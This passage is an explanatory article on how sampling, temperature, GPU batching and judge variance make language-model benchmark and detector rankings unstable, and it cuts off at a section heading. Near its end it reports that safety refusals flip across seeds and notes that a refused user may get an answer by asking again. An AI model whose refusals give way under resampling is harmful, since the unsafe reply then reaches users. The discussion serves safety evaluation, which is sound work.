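# How random variation in language model outputs distorts comparisons between models and between detection methods

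## What is being compared, and where does chance enter?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies, researchers and governments compare these models by asking each one the same questions and ranking them by the share they answer correctly. They compare detectors in much the same way. A detector is any method that labels or scores text or code for a property such as an invented fact (a "hallucination"), machine authorship, harmful content or a security flaw. Both kinds of comparison usually produce a table with one number per system, and readers tend to assume that the systems ranked higher are better.

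Most language models, though, can give different answers when asked the same question twice. A second run of the same test would have produced somewhat different numbers in the table, and quite possibly a different ranking.

### How a model writes an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes writing as a loop. The model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text before repeating the process. The deliberate randomness enters when the rule picks a token, after the model has computed the probabilities.

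*Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) tests several models on spatial reasoning with questions such as "You are watching the sun set. Which direction are you facing?" If a weak model gives "west" a probability of 60%, "east" 30% and "north" 10%, and the program draws a token at random in those proportions, the model gets the question right six times in ten.

The temperature setting changes the proportions before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the 60, 30 and 10 unchanged. At 0.5 they become roughly 78, 20 and 2, and at 2 they flatten to about 47, 33 and 19. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two limits. As the temperature rises without bound, every token becomes equally likely, and as it falls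 towards zero, all the probability concentrates on the single most likely token. Always taking that token is called greedy decoding, or informally "temperature zero".

Temperature on its own never rules a token out. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token will depend on it. Many systems therefore also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling (or top-p), which keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen share of the total probability, so the number of candidates varies from step to step. Under both methods, the next token is still drawn at random whenever more than one candidate remains.

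Many evaluators use greedy decoding, which removes the noise from random draws. But greedy text tends to fall into repetitive loops, because each likely token makes the same choice more likely the next time. Greedy decoding also measures something different from sampling. On the sunset question, sampling gives the right answer 60% of the time, while greedy decoding gives it every time. If "east" had been slightly more likely than the right answer, greedy decoding would have been wrong every time, even though sampling would still have had a decent chance of being right. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the general point that one fixed output can hide a wide spread of probabilities.

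Greedy decoding and sampling can give the same model different scores. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) tested four open models both ways, with 50 sampled answers per question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 24.8% on the reasoning test MuSR with greedy decoding and 29.0% on average with sampling. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it scored higher with greedy decoding, 74.5% against 71.1%. These models are old by now, but whatever a model's age, its score partly reflects the decoding rule, and nobody can say in advance which rule will give the higher score.

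A temperature of zero also does not guarantee identical outputs in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that outputs from commercial services still vary at that setting. The variation comes from how servers carry out the arithmetic.

### From a prompt to a published ranking

An item is one question, task or code sample in a test set. A run is one pass of a model or detector over all the items. The score is the average mark across the items in a run, where a right output usually gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. For example, an evaluator might want to know which of two models is better at school physics.

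Chance first enters when the evaluator chooses the items. Thousands of other questions would have served equally well, and one model may be stronger on optics and the other on mechanics, so the scores depend on which questions are chosen. Wang (2025) gives a simple example in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, where one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models are deterministic, so that every rerun gives the same scores, the second has no reliable lead, because a fresh draw of 100 questions would typically move either score by about five. This variation is item noise, which Wang calls data noise.

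Whether item noise matters depends on the claim. In a summary of its report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), the US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. It notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Wang gives a driving theory test with public questions as an example where only the fixed set counts. Readers of a school-physics ranking, however, want to know about physics questions in general.

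The evaluator sends each question to each model and gets back a sampled answer. Each model has its own probability of answering a given question correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that on harder tests many of these probabilities were well between zero and one, whereas on GSM8K, a set of simpler maths problems, more of them were close to zero or one. Most benchmarks take a single output per question, so a question the model has a 50% chance of getting right is recorded as either a success or a failure. The resulting variation in the score is sampling noise. When the model acts as an agent, browsing or running programs, its environment can add more noise. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists the environment as a source of randomness alongside sampling, hardware and the evaluation procedure.

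Some attempts cannot be graded because the server times out, the reply hits its length limit, the model refuses, or the grading program cannot read the answer's format. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), a study of how models handle flawed engineering tasks, reports 456 calls in one round of data collection. They gave 447 replies in the expected format, one that the software could not parse and eight non-answers. The nine failures make up 2% of the calls, and Wang's two models were only two points apart. Few evaluators foresee every way an attempt can fail, and the study discloses that three of its grading rules for non-answers were set or corrected while the runs were under way.

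Grading can also add chance. A program that checks a multiple-choice letter adds none, but open-ended answers usually go to a judge, which is another language model with a marking scheme and is subject to all the variation just described. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a small Tamil language model, one judge at temperature zero graded the same file of 100 replies four times and passed 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them. The replies never changed, so the model under test contributed nothing to that spread. In two grading passes, the judge also used up its output allowance reasoning about 21 long items and never wrote a verdict, so the researchers had to have those items graded again.

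Eleven points is a lot, and other judges are more consistent. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), which generated school test questions and had a model grade them, reports one to two points of judge noise in its pass rates. It had 2,778 items with repeat verdicts, and its judge failed only 2 to 4% of production items, which leaves far fewer borderline cases where the verdict could change.

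Finally, the evaluator averages each model's marks, sorts the models and publishes the ranking. The ranking doesn't show the size of the gaps, so a lead of one question and a lead of ten both look like a lead of one place.

### Thirty questions, two equal models

To see how much chance can do by itself, suppose the evaluator has 30 questions and each of the two models has exactly a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. Every attempt produces an answer, and the grading is perfect. Neither model is better, so a fair test should show a tie.

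Two identical models that each have a 50% chance of answering any of 30 questions correctly will tie exactly about 10% of the time. Each model's total routinely falls anywhere from 12 to 18. If one model gets 13 right and the other 16, their scores are 43% and 53%. A gap of at least three questions, or 10 percentage points, occurs in about 52% of such comparisons, and a gap of at least five occurs in about a quarter. So an evaluator who runs each model once will find a gap of ten points or more over half the time, even though the models are identical.

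Chance can put the weaker of two models ahead. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other has a 50% chance, the weaker model still finishes strictly ahead in about 18% of single-run comparisons.

If the evaluator runs each of the two equal models ten times and averages the scores, a gap of ten points or more appears less than 2% of the time. This assumes that each model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly on each run. Suppose instead that each model always gives the same answer to a given question and answers half of all physics questions correctly, with the two models' halves unrelated. A random draw of 30 questions still produces a gap of ten points or more 52% of the time, but ten more runs on those questions would reproduce the same gap each time, and only new questions would shrink it. The evaluator cannot tell from a single run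 per model which of these situations holds.

### Errors that survive repetition

Random noise sometimes raises a score and sometimes lowers it, so it averages out over enough repeats of the right kind. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, describes systematic error in *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About* as hidden bias in the design of the experiment.

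A rule for dropping failures can easily produce a gap between equally accurate models. Suppose both models answer 15 of the 30 questions correctly. Model A gives wrong answers to the other 15. Model B gives wrong answers to ten of them, and on the five hardest it reasons until it hits the length limit and returns nothing. An evaluator who discards unusable outputs divides B's 15 by 25 and reports 60%, against 50% for A. This ten-point gap looks just like the one that came from coin tosses. But if B keeps hitting the limit on the same hard questions, a hundred more runs won't remove the gap and will make it look better established.

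This kind of selection can happen unintentionally. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* notes that its items with repeat verdicts were not a random sample. Ten of the 19 regraded batches were graded again because the first pass had returned errors on some items, and an item counted only if every pass had scored it. Items that tend to cause grader errors are therefore likely to be underrepresented in the data used to measure the grader's stability.

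A model's score can also depend on which service the evaluator uses to reach it. Blackwell and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 questions, 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's own, with the temperature at zero. The average scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a gap of less than one question in a hundred, which a single pair of runs could not reveal. If the services were identical, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 1.3% of the time, so the result is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference in hosting. Averaging over more runs would further reduce the random noise but would not remove such a difference.

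Judges also have consistent biases. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* (da Silveira, Olivera and colleagues) lists several, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position. Asking the same judge five times gives a more stable result but does not remove the bias. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) states that "repeatability is not validity" after measuring its own judge.

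Whether an error counts as random or systematic therefore depends partly on what the evaluator repeats. Messing examined a safety test of 141 items with three judge models and found that differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance (a measure of spread) in the average safety score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. With only one judge, its severity shifts the average score by a fixed amount, which more runs don't reduce. With several judges, their differences begin to average out, but any bias they all share remains.

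### Why detectors have the same problem

The arithmetic of the 30-item example is the same for two detectors, with code samples in place of questions and right labels in place of right answers. Two equally good vulnerability scanners, each with an even chance of labelling each sample correctly, will differ by ten points or more in about 52% of single-run comparisons. Results can be even noisier when real cases are rare. If only five of the 30 samples contain a flaw, one lucky catch raises the share of flaws found by 20 points.

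Many detectors are language models or use one to produce a score, so they have sampling noise too. A cut-off amplifies the effect of this noise. In *Interrupting the Loop*, the judge gave the same passage 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. A detector that flagged everything above 5 would have flagged the passage only on the first night.

A detector that follows a fixed formula avoids this, but its score still depends on which samples are in the test and, if a model wrote them, on what that model happened to generate. The score also depends on the labels treated as the truth. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) examines methods for predicting when a model's answer is wrong. Researchers often score such methods against the verdicts of a judge model, and the paper found that the same judge model can give different verdicts when its prompt changes.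 Sampling from the judge added further variation, though its temperature had a relatively minor effect. Rewording the judge's prompt could therefore reverse the ranking of two detectors even if their outputs stayed the same.

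## Why do identical requests give different outputs, even at temperature zero?

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so if the output still varies at temperature zero, the probabilities must have changed between requests. They change by tiny amounts, partly because of how computers add numbers.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

A computer stores most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of leading digits and round off the rest, so their sum can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose the computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

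Models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven digits, both orders give the same result. Longer lists have many more possible totals. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

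A language model adds up thousands of products at a time to compute each probability, so rounding can affect the result at many points. But rounding doesn't explain why the order of addition would change from one request to the next. The older explanation, given by Yuan and colleagues, is thread scheduling: a graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among many cores working in parallel and adds their results in the order they finish. In September 2025, the AI lab Thinking Machines argued that this is not the real cause.

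For its simplest evidence, the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit, even though the cores were working in parallel. Anyone with a GPU can repeat this test. The programs that generate text nearly always combine partial sums in a fixed order, so the result doesn't depend on which core finishes first.

Identical requests can be processed in batches of different sizes. A server groups requests from different users into batches because the hardware runs more efficiently that way, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself. In a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may divide each sum among several cores and add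 up the pieces at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result.

A user's output therefore depends on how many other people's requests the server is processing at the same time. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would return the same outputs, but no user can arrange that. Thinking Machines expects the same problem on other kinds of processor, because servers that use them also batch requests.

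A difference in the last digits usually doesn't change the output, because the most probable token is well ahead of the rest, but it can when two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model assigned "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one computer set-up, but "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% on another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word on each set-up, and the rest of the output built on that word.

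Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences.

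Once two outputs for the same request differ, they rarely return to the same text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

### Which tokens are at risk

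Rerunning a request shows only the changes in output that happen to occur. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) instead measured how the underlying token probabilities varied. They ran exam questions through four open models 50 times each, alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four types of processor. At each step, they recorded how far the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens moved, stopping where the texts diverged. About 90% of these probabilities moved by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% moved by as much as five points. The 90% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most of the ten tokens had probabilities near zero to begin with.

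How far a token's probability moved depended mainly on the probability itself. The movement was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8 (the paper's abstract puts the range at 0.1 to 0.9). A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs all logits by similar amounts, but the same change in a logit has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, adding 0.1 to one logit moves a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but moves a probability of 99% only to about 99.1%.

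At temperature zero, a token can flip only if its probability is in the middle range, but not every such token flips. A token that drops from 75% to 70% is still the most probable, so greedy decoding still picks it. Above temperature zero, Fu and colleagues expect the shifts to noticeably affect the text, since every probability influences which token is sampled. That is true of any single reply, but the shifts matter less for an evaluator's score. A token with a 50% chance already comes out differently half the time, and moving its chance to 52% on one request and 48% on the next adds very little variation.

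The movements were about the same size on all four processors and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Fu and colleagues conclude that some models look less stable because they have more undecided tokens or write longer answers, and that the probabilities from one run might be enough to predict how unstable a model will be. They haven't tested that prediction, and every model in the study was small enough to fit on a single GPU.

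### How much the variation moves scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test results by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, over 90% of one reasoning model's answers on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, differed between at least two set-ups, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

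Across set-ups, the same model's accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The paper's much-repeated figure of 9% comes from this result. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so nine points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500 the standard deviation was about one point, even though the text of nearly all the answers had diverged, because two different derivations often reach the same result.

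These figures compare different machines, as when a researcher tries to reproduce somebody else's result. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) instead repeated the same test under the same settings. They ran five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 percentage points higher than the worst.

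Fifteen points is the largest gap among 80 combinations of model, task and prompting style. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs is also usually about three times the standard deviation, so a typical single run was much closer to the average than that figure suggests. Still, none of the five models gave repeatable accuracy on every task, and many published rankings depend on differences of a few points.

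The study introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@N is the share of questions on which all N runs gave exactly the same text, and TARa@N is the share on which all N gave the same answer once a program had extracted it. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different for the first and the same for the second. With example questions in the prompt, GPT-4o's results on two of the tasks were:

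| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions (250 questions) | 46% | 99.6% |
| College mathematics (100 questions) | 0% | 50% |

The right-hand column is the one that matters to an evaluator. On the first task the varying text was harmless, but on the second, GPT-4o changed its answer to half of the questions at some point in the ten runs. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are right. If a question counted as correct when any of the ten runs got it right, GPT-4o would score 88% in mathematics, and if all ten had to be right, it would score 44%. No single run scored at either extreme, and the median was 69%.

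Longer answers were less stable, as expected from the mechanism, because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Atil and colleagues could only guess at the cause inside companies' servers, but when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its outputs were identical every time. A workshop published the study in December 2025 as *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*. The models tested are now well out of date, but the servers of newer ones also batch requests.

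No known simple rule predicts which conditions cause the most variation. Yuan and colleagues found that probabilities varied more with small batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found more variation with large ones. These results may not conflict, because Yuan's group compared machines and Fu's group changed the other requests in the batch. But neither result justifies advising evaluators to use a particular batch size.

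Temperature zero still removes most of the noise. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, points out that the remaining noise affects only the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability, while sampling can change any answer the model is not certain of.

### Ignored settings and silent changes

Many evaluators also set a seed, a starting number for the program that makes the random draws. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws. At temperature zero there are no draws, which is why Atil and colleagues' fixed seed didn't help. With sampling, a seed helps only while the probabilities stay exactly the same. Suppose "west" has a probability of 0.6 and "east" has the rest, and the program answers "west" whenever its draw is below 0.6. A draw of 0.5995 produces "west", but if rounding lowers the probability of "west" to 0.599, the same draw produces "east".

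OpenAI's service accepts a seed and returns a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice when the underlying system has changed. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the company promises only "mostly consistent" outputs even when the seed and fingerprint both match.

Some services don't apply the temperature setting. Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for the reasoning models it hosts. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study that gave language models a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's own service returns an error when a request to such a model sets the temperature, but that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The study confirmed this in June 2026 with a request to GPT-5.5 at temperature 1.5. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting the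 temperature for its reasoning model causes no error but has no effect. Two requests to that model at "temperature zero" produced the same correct answer with differently worded derivations. A table that lists every model at temperature zero may therefore compare some models under greedy decoding with others under ordinary sampling.

The model can also change. Joshi and colleagues warn that providers may put a new version behind an existing name without telling anyone. If an evaluator tests one model in March and another in June, an update in between can look like a difference between the models, and repeating the runs in June won't reveal it. Running both in the same week and recording the date and fingerprint narrows down the possible explanations.

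Even the prompt can change unnoticed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the hidden instructions at the start of every conversation. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text on the second day. The changed date alone made up to 37.6% of prompts give different outputs on different GPUs. The researchers could easily have blamed the hardware, and they fixed the date in all their reported results.

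### Deterministic inference and its cost

Deterministic inference means running a trained model so that the same request always gives the same output. The direct way to achieve this is to use batch-invariant kernels throughout. They are slower because they cannot adjust how they split sums to suit the current batch. In Thinking Machines' test on one GPU, 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

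The two best-known open programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted the idea. SGLang's developers announced their version the same month in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Gond and colleagues then found that a single request for deterministic output can slow a whole batch. Their server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests running together, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic output, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

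Their own system, LLM-42, generates text with ordinary fast kernels and then rechecks recent tokens in blocks of a fixed size. If the tokens don't match, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back, and requests that don't require determinism skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the ordinary kernels, but pads the batches to control the sizes the kernels process. It reports 15% to 324% more output per second than batch-invariant inference. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its deterministic system adds only about 1.8% to response times. Each paper promotes its own method, and they use different hardware, models and baselines, so the slowdown could be anywhere from almost nothing to half the server's speed.

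A server's deterministic mode does not always produce identical logits. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested recent versions of vLLM and SGLang by comparing logits bit by bit. They varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, whether it processed text all at once or token by token, and whether it reused stored results from earlier requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching logits in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's deterministic mode did too with one set of attention kernels, but with another set the logits matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between all-at-once and token-by-token processing.

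On Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, every deterministic mode Qin and colleagues tried failed some comparisons of every kind. A mismatch in the logits may not change any tokens, and they don't treat every mismatch as a bug. But evaluators who switch on a deterministic mode should check that it works for their model by repeating some requests under realistic load. Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a formal proof supports its design.

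Outputs can still differ between types of GPU, because batch-invariant kernels do their arithmetic differently on different chips. Yuan and colleagues store the model in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which makes the errors so small that they rarely change a token. Fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged with this method. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition for the layers that do most of the computation. Those layers gave exactly the same results on three generations of Nvidia GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as Yuan and colleagues' method.

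People who run open models on their own machines can do all of this, but users of a company's service can't choose the model's kernels or batch sizes.

### A repeatable result is still one draw

Determinism, where it works, makes a result repeatable, which is valuable for finding software faults and checking someone else's numbers. But a repeatable result can still be unrepresentative, so determinism doesn't solve the problem of noisy comparisons. Suppose a deterministic server with a fixed seed gives one of the two equally good models from the 30-question example 13 right answers and the other 16. Every rerun with that seed will repeat the gap, which makes it look certain, but a different seed might well put the other model ahead.

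Greedy decoding has no seed to change, but small changes elsewhere have a similar effect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts at temperature zero and counted distinct outputs. For GPT-4o mini, exact repeats gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs, and slightly altered prompts raised this to 57%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Deterministic inference would eliminate the variation between exact repeats but leave most of the extra variation from rewording, and it would not remove the variation introduced by a new version of the model. If a developer adjusts a prompt and the score rises by two points on a deterministic server, the adjustment caused the rise, but perhaps only by changing which token was chosen in a few near-ties, which another harmless rewording would reverse.

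Joshi and colleagues go much further and claim that deterministic inference "kills" what matters in a language model. They argue that a model defines a distribution of possible replies, and that a test that looks at one reply per prompt will miss both abilities and dangers. A model that looks reliable on the standard wording of a question may fail on paraphrases, and a harmful reply that comes up once in a few hundred attempts will probably not appear in a single run.

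They are right about single runs, but their argument is mostly against greedy decoding, which deterministic inference doesn't require. Qin and colleagues define determinism as getting the same output from the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator, and an evaluator can change that starting state as often as they like.

Others doubt that identical output is worth pursuing. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), writing about software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, suggest asking which differences affect later steps. Two differently written programs that pass the same tests can count as the same result, but one changed word can lead a coding agent to call a different tool and reach a different result. In an ordinary benchmark, the later step is scoring, so an evaluator can ignore variation in wording that doesn't change the scores.

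An evaluator with an open model and a working deterministic server can get both repeatability and a fair sample by running the test under 50 different seeds and publishing the list of seeds. Anyone with the same set-up can then reproduce each run exactly, and the spread among the scores shows how much the score depends on the seed.

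## How far do scores and rankings move between identical runs?

When researchers run the same test many times with nothing changed, a score on a test of 500 tasks typically lands a point or two from its average, and a score on a test of 30 questions typically lands about five points from it. Two systems' scores can both vary between runs and still rank in the same order every time.

### Coding agents on 500 tasks

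An agent is a language model working in a loop. A program called a scaffold carries out the commands the model writes, such as searching or editing files, and returns the results for the model's next step. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that users reported in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether it resolved the issue. The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 issues, for a total of 60,000 attempts averaging about 31 commands each.

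The best of the ten runs scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, depending on the configuration. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% on the R2E-Gym scaffold, but its runs scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4%. A developer who made a change that had no effect on this agent, and happened to get the worst run before it and the best run after it, could report an improvement of five points, which is more than the two or three points that many papers claim.

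Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between runs. In four of the six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was higher at zero than at the temperature the model's developers recommend, and in the other two it was the same. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so these results are only weak evidence that temperature zero increases the variation, but stronger evidence that it doesn't reduce it much.

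At temperature zero, a short answer may contain no near-tie between tokens, but an agent's attempt is long, and one early difference is enough to make two attempts diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded the first token at which two attempts at the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding, the median position was the 5th token at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at zero, both very near the start of the attempt.

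Qwen3-32B made two attempts at temperature zero to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the model searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed the tests.

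Temperature also changed how well one model performed. On the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. On R2E-Gym, it solved 34.4% and 19.2%. These gaps are about ten times the standard deviation of a single run. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Greedy decoding's tendency to fall into repetitive loops might also contribute. Devstral-2, a larger coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. An evaluator who sets every model to zero for fairness would cut DeepSWE-preview's score by more than a third and barely change Devstral-2's.

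### Small mathematics tests

Scores vary more between runs on short tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests: the 30-problem AIME'24, the 40-problem AMC'23 and MATH500. The paper's text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, which looks too high for most of its own data. In its main results table, they are mostly between 3 and 7 points on the two short tests and never exceed 9. On MATH500 they are mostly below 2.

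The same researchers then retested published methods for improving reasoning models, using one set-up for all of them and ten seeds on the short tests. Many of the methods start from a small DeepSeek model, R1-Distill 1.5B, and apply reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards right answers. Some of the results on AIME'24 were:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds |
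|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (the starting point) | 28.7% | 4.8 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 5.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 |

The reported gains of 10 to 15% for Open-RS on several tests disappeared, but DeepScaleR's gains held up. DeepScaleR also scored higher than its starting model on the following year's competition, AIME'25 (30.3% against 22.3%), and on MATH500 (87.8% against 84.9%). Gains from training on worked solutions from stronger models held up well too. OpenThinker, which was trained this way from a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, against 12.3% for the Qwen model.

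Random noise can't fully explain the claimed gains, though people often cite this study as proof that it produced them. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the original evaluation of Open-RS averaged scores over 32 answers per question, which would leave a standard deviation of only about one point. A ten-point gain that vanishes on retesting must then come mostly from something systematic, such as different software or a baseline that the developers ran under poor settings.

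The study's main chart may also make some methods look worse than they are. It compares the improvements with the spread of single runs of the starting model, and the study concludes that they fall within that spread. But an average over ten seeds is about three times as precise as a single run. STILL-3's six-point lead on AIME'24 is more than sampling noise would usually produce with ten seeds on each side. The evidence against STILL-3 is that its lead shrank to less than two points on AIME'25.

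In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested several of their own models and some competitors on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, running each model 50 times with the same prompt and temperature. A 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored from 30% to 70%, a difference of 12 problems, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%. Even five-run averages could differ by 5 to 10 points between sets, which may be why different groups had published different scores for the same models.

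### Refusals and unsafe answers

Safety tests often send each harmful request once and record whether the model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 such requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of requests received different labels across the five seeds at temperature zero, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1.0. Unlike the coding agents, these models were steadier at temperature zero. Their replies were at most 512 tokens long, and for Llama 3.1 8B, all five seeds produced exactly the same text for 73% of requests at temperature zero.

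Some of the flips come from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of those requests. The three-way labels also inflate the count, because a move from a refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip. Over all 20 settings, 24.9% of requests changed label on average. With only two labels, this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as unsafe and 11.4% if they count as safe.

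The unstable requests were concentrated in a few subjects. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called one unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The models also complied most often with copyright requests, 46% of the time. Many of the flips therefore concern whether to reproduce a song or a passage from a book, and the overall rates would be a poor guide to how often a model's replies flip on requests about weapons.

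Flips on single requests partly cancel out in a model's overall refusal rate. If the flips are independent, a rate near 80% on 876 requests has a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points. Qwen 3 8B refused 92.5% of the time, far more than the other three models, and no plausible run would change that. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B refused 79.3% and 78.5% of the time, so they could easily change places in another run, though the study doesn't show this happening. Single flips matter for safety even when the overall rate is steady, because a user who is refused can ask again and may get an answer.

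### Which tests move the most

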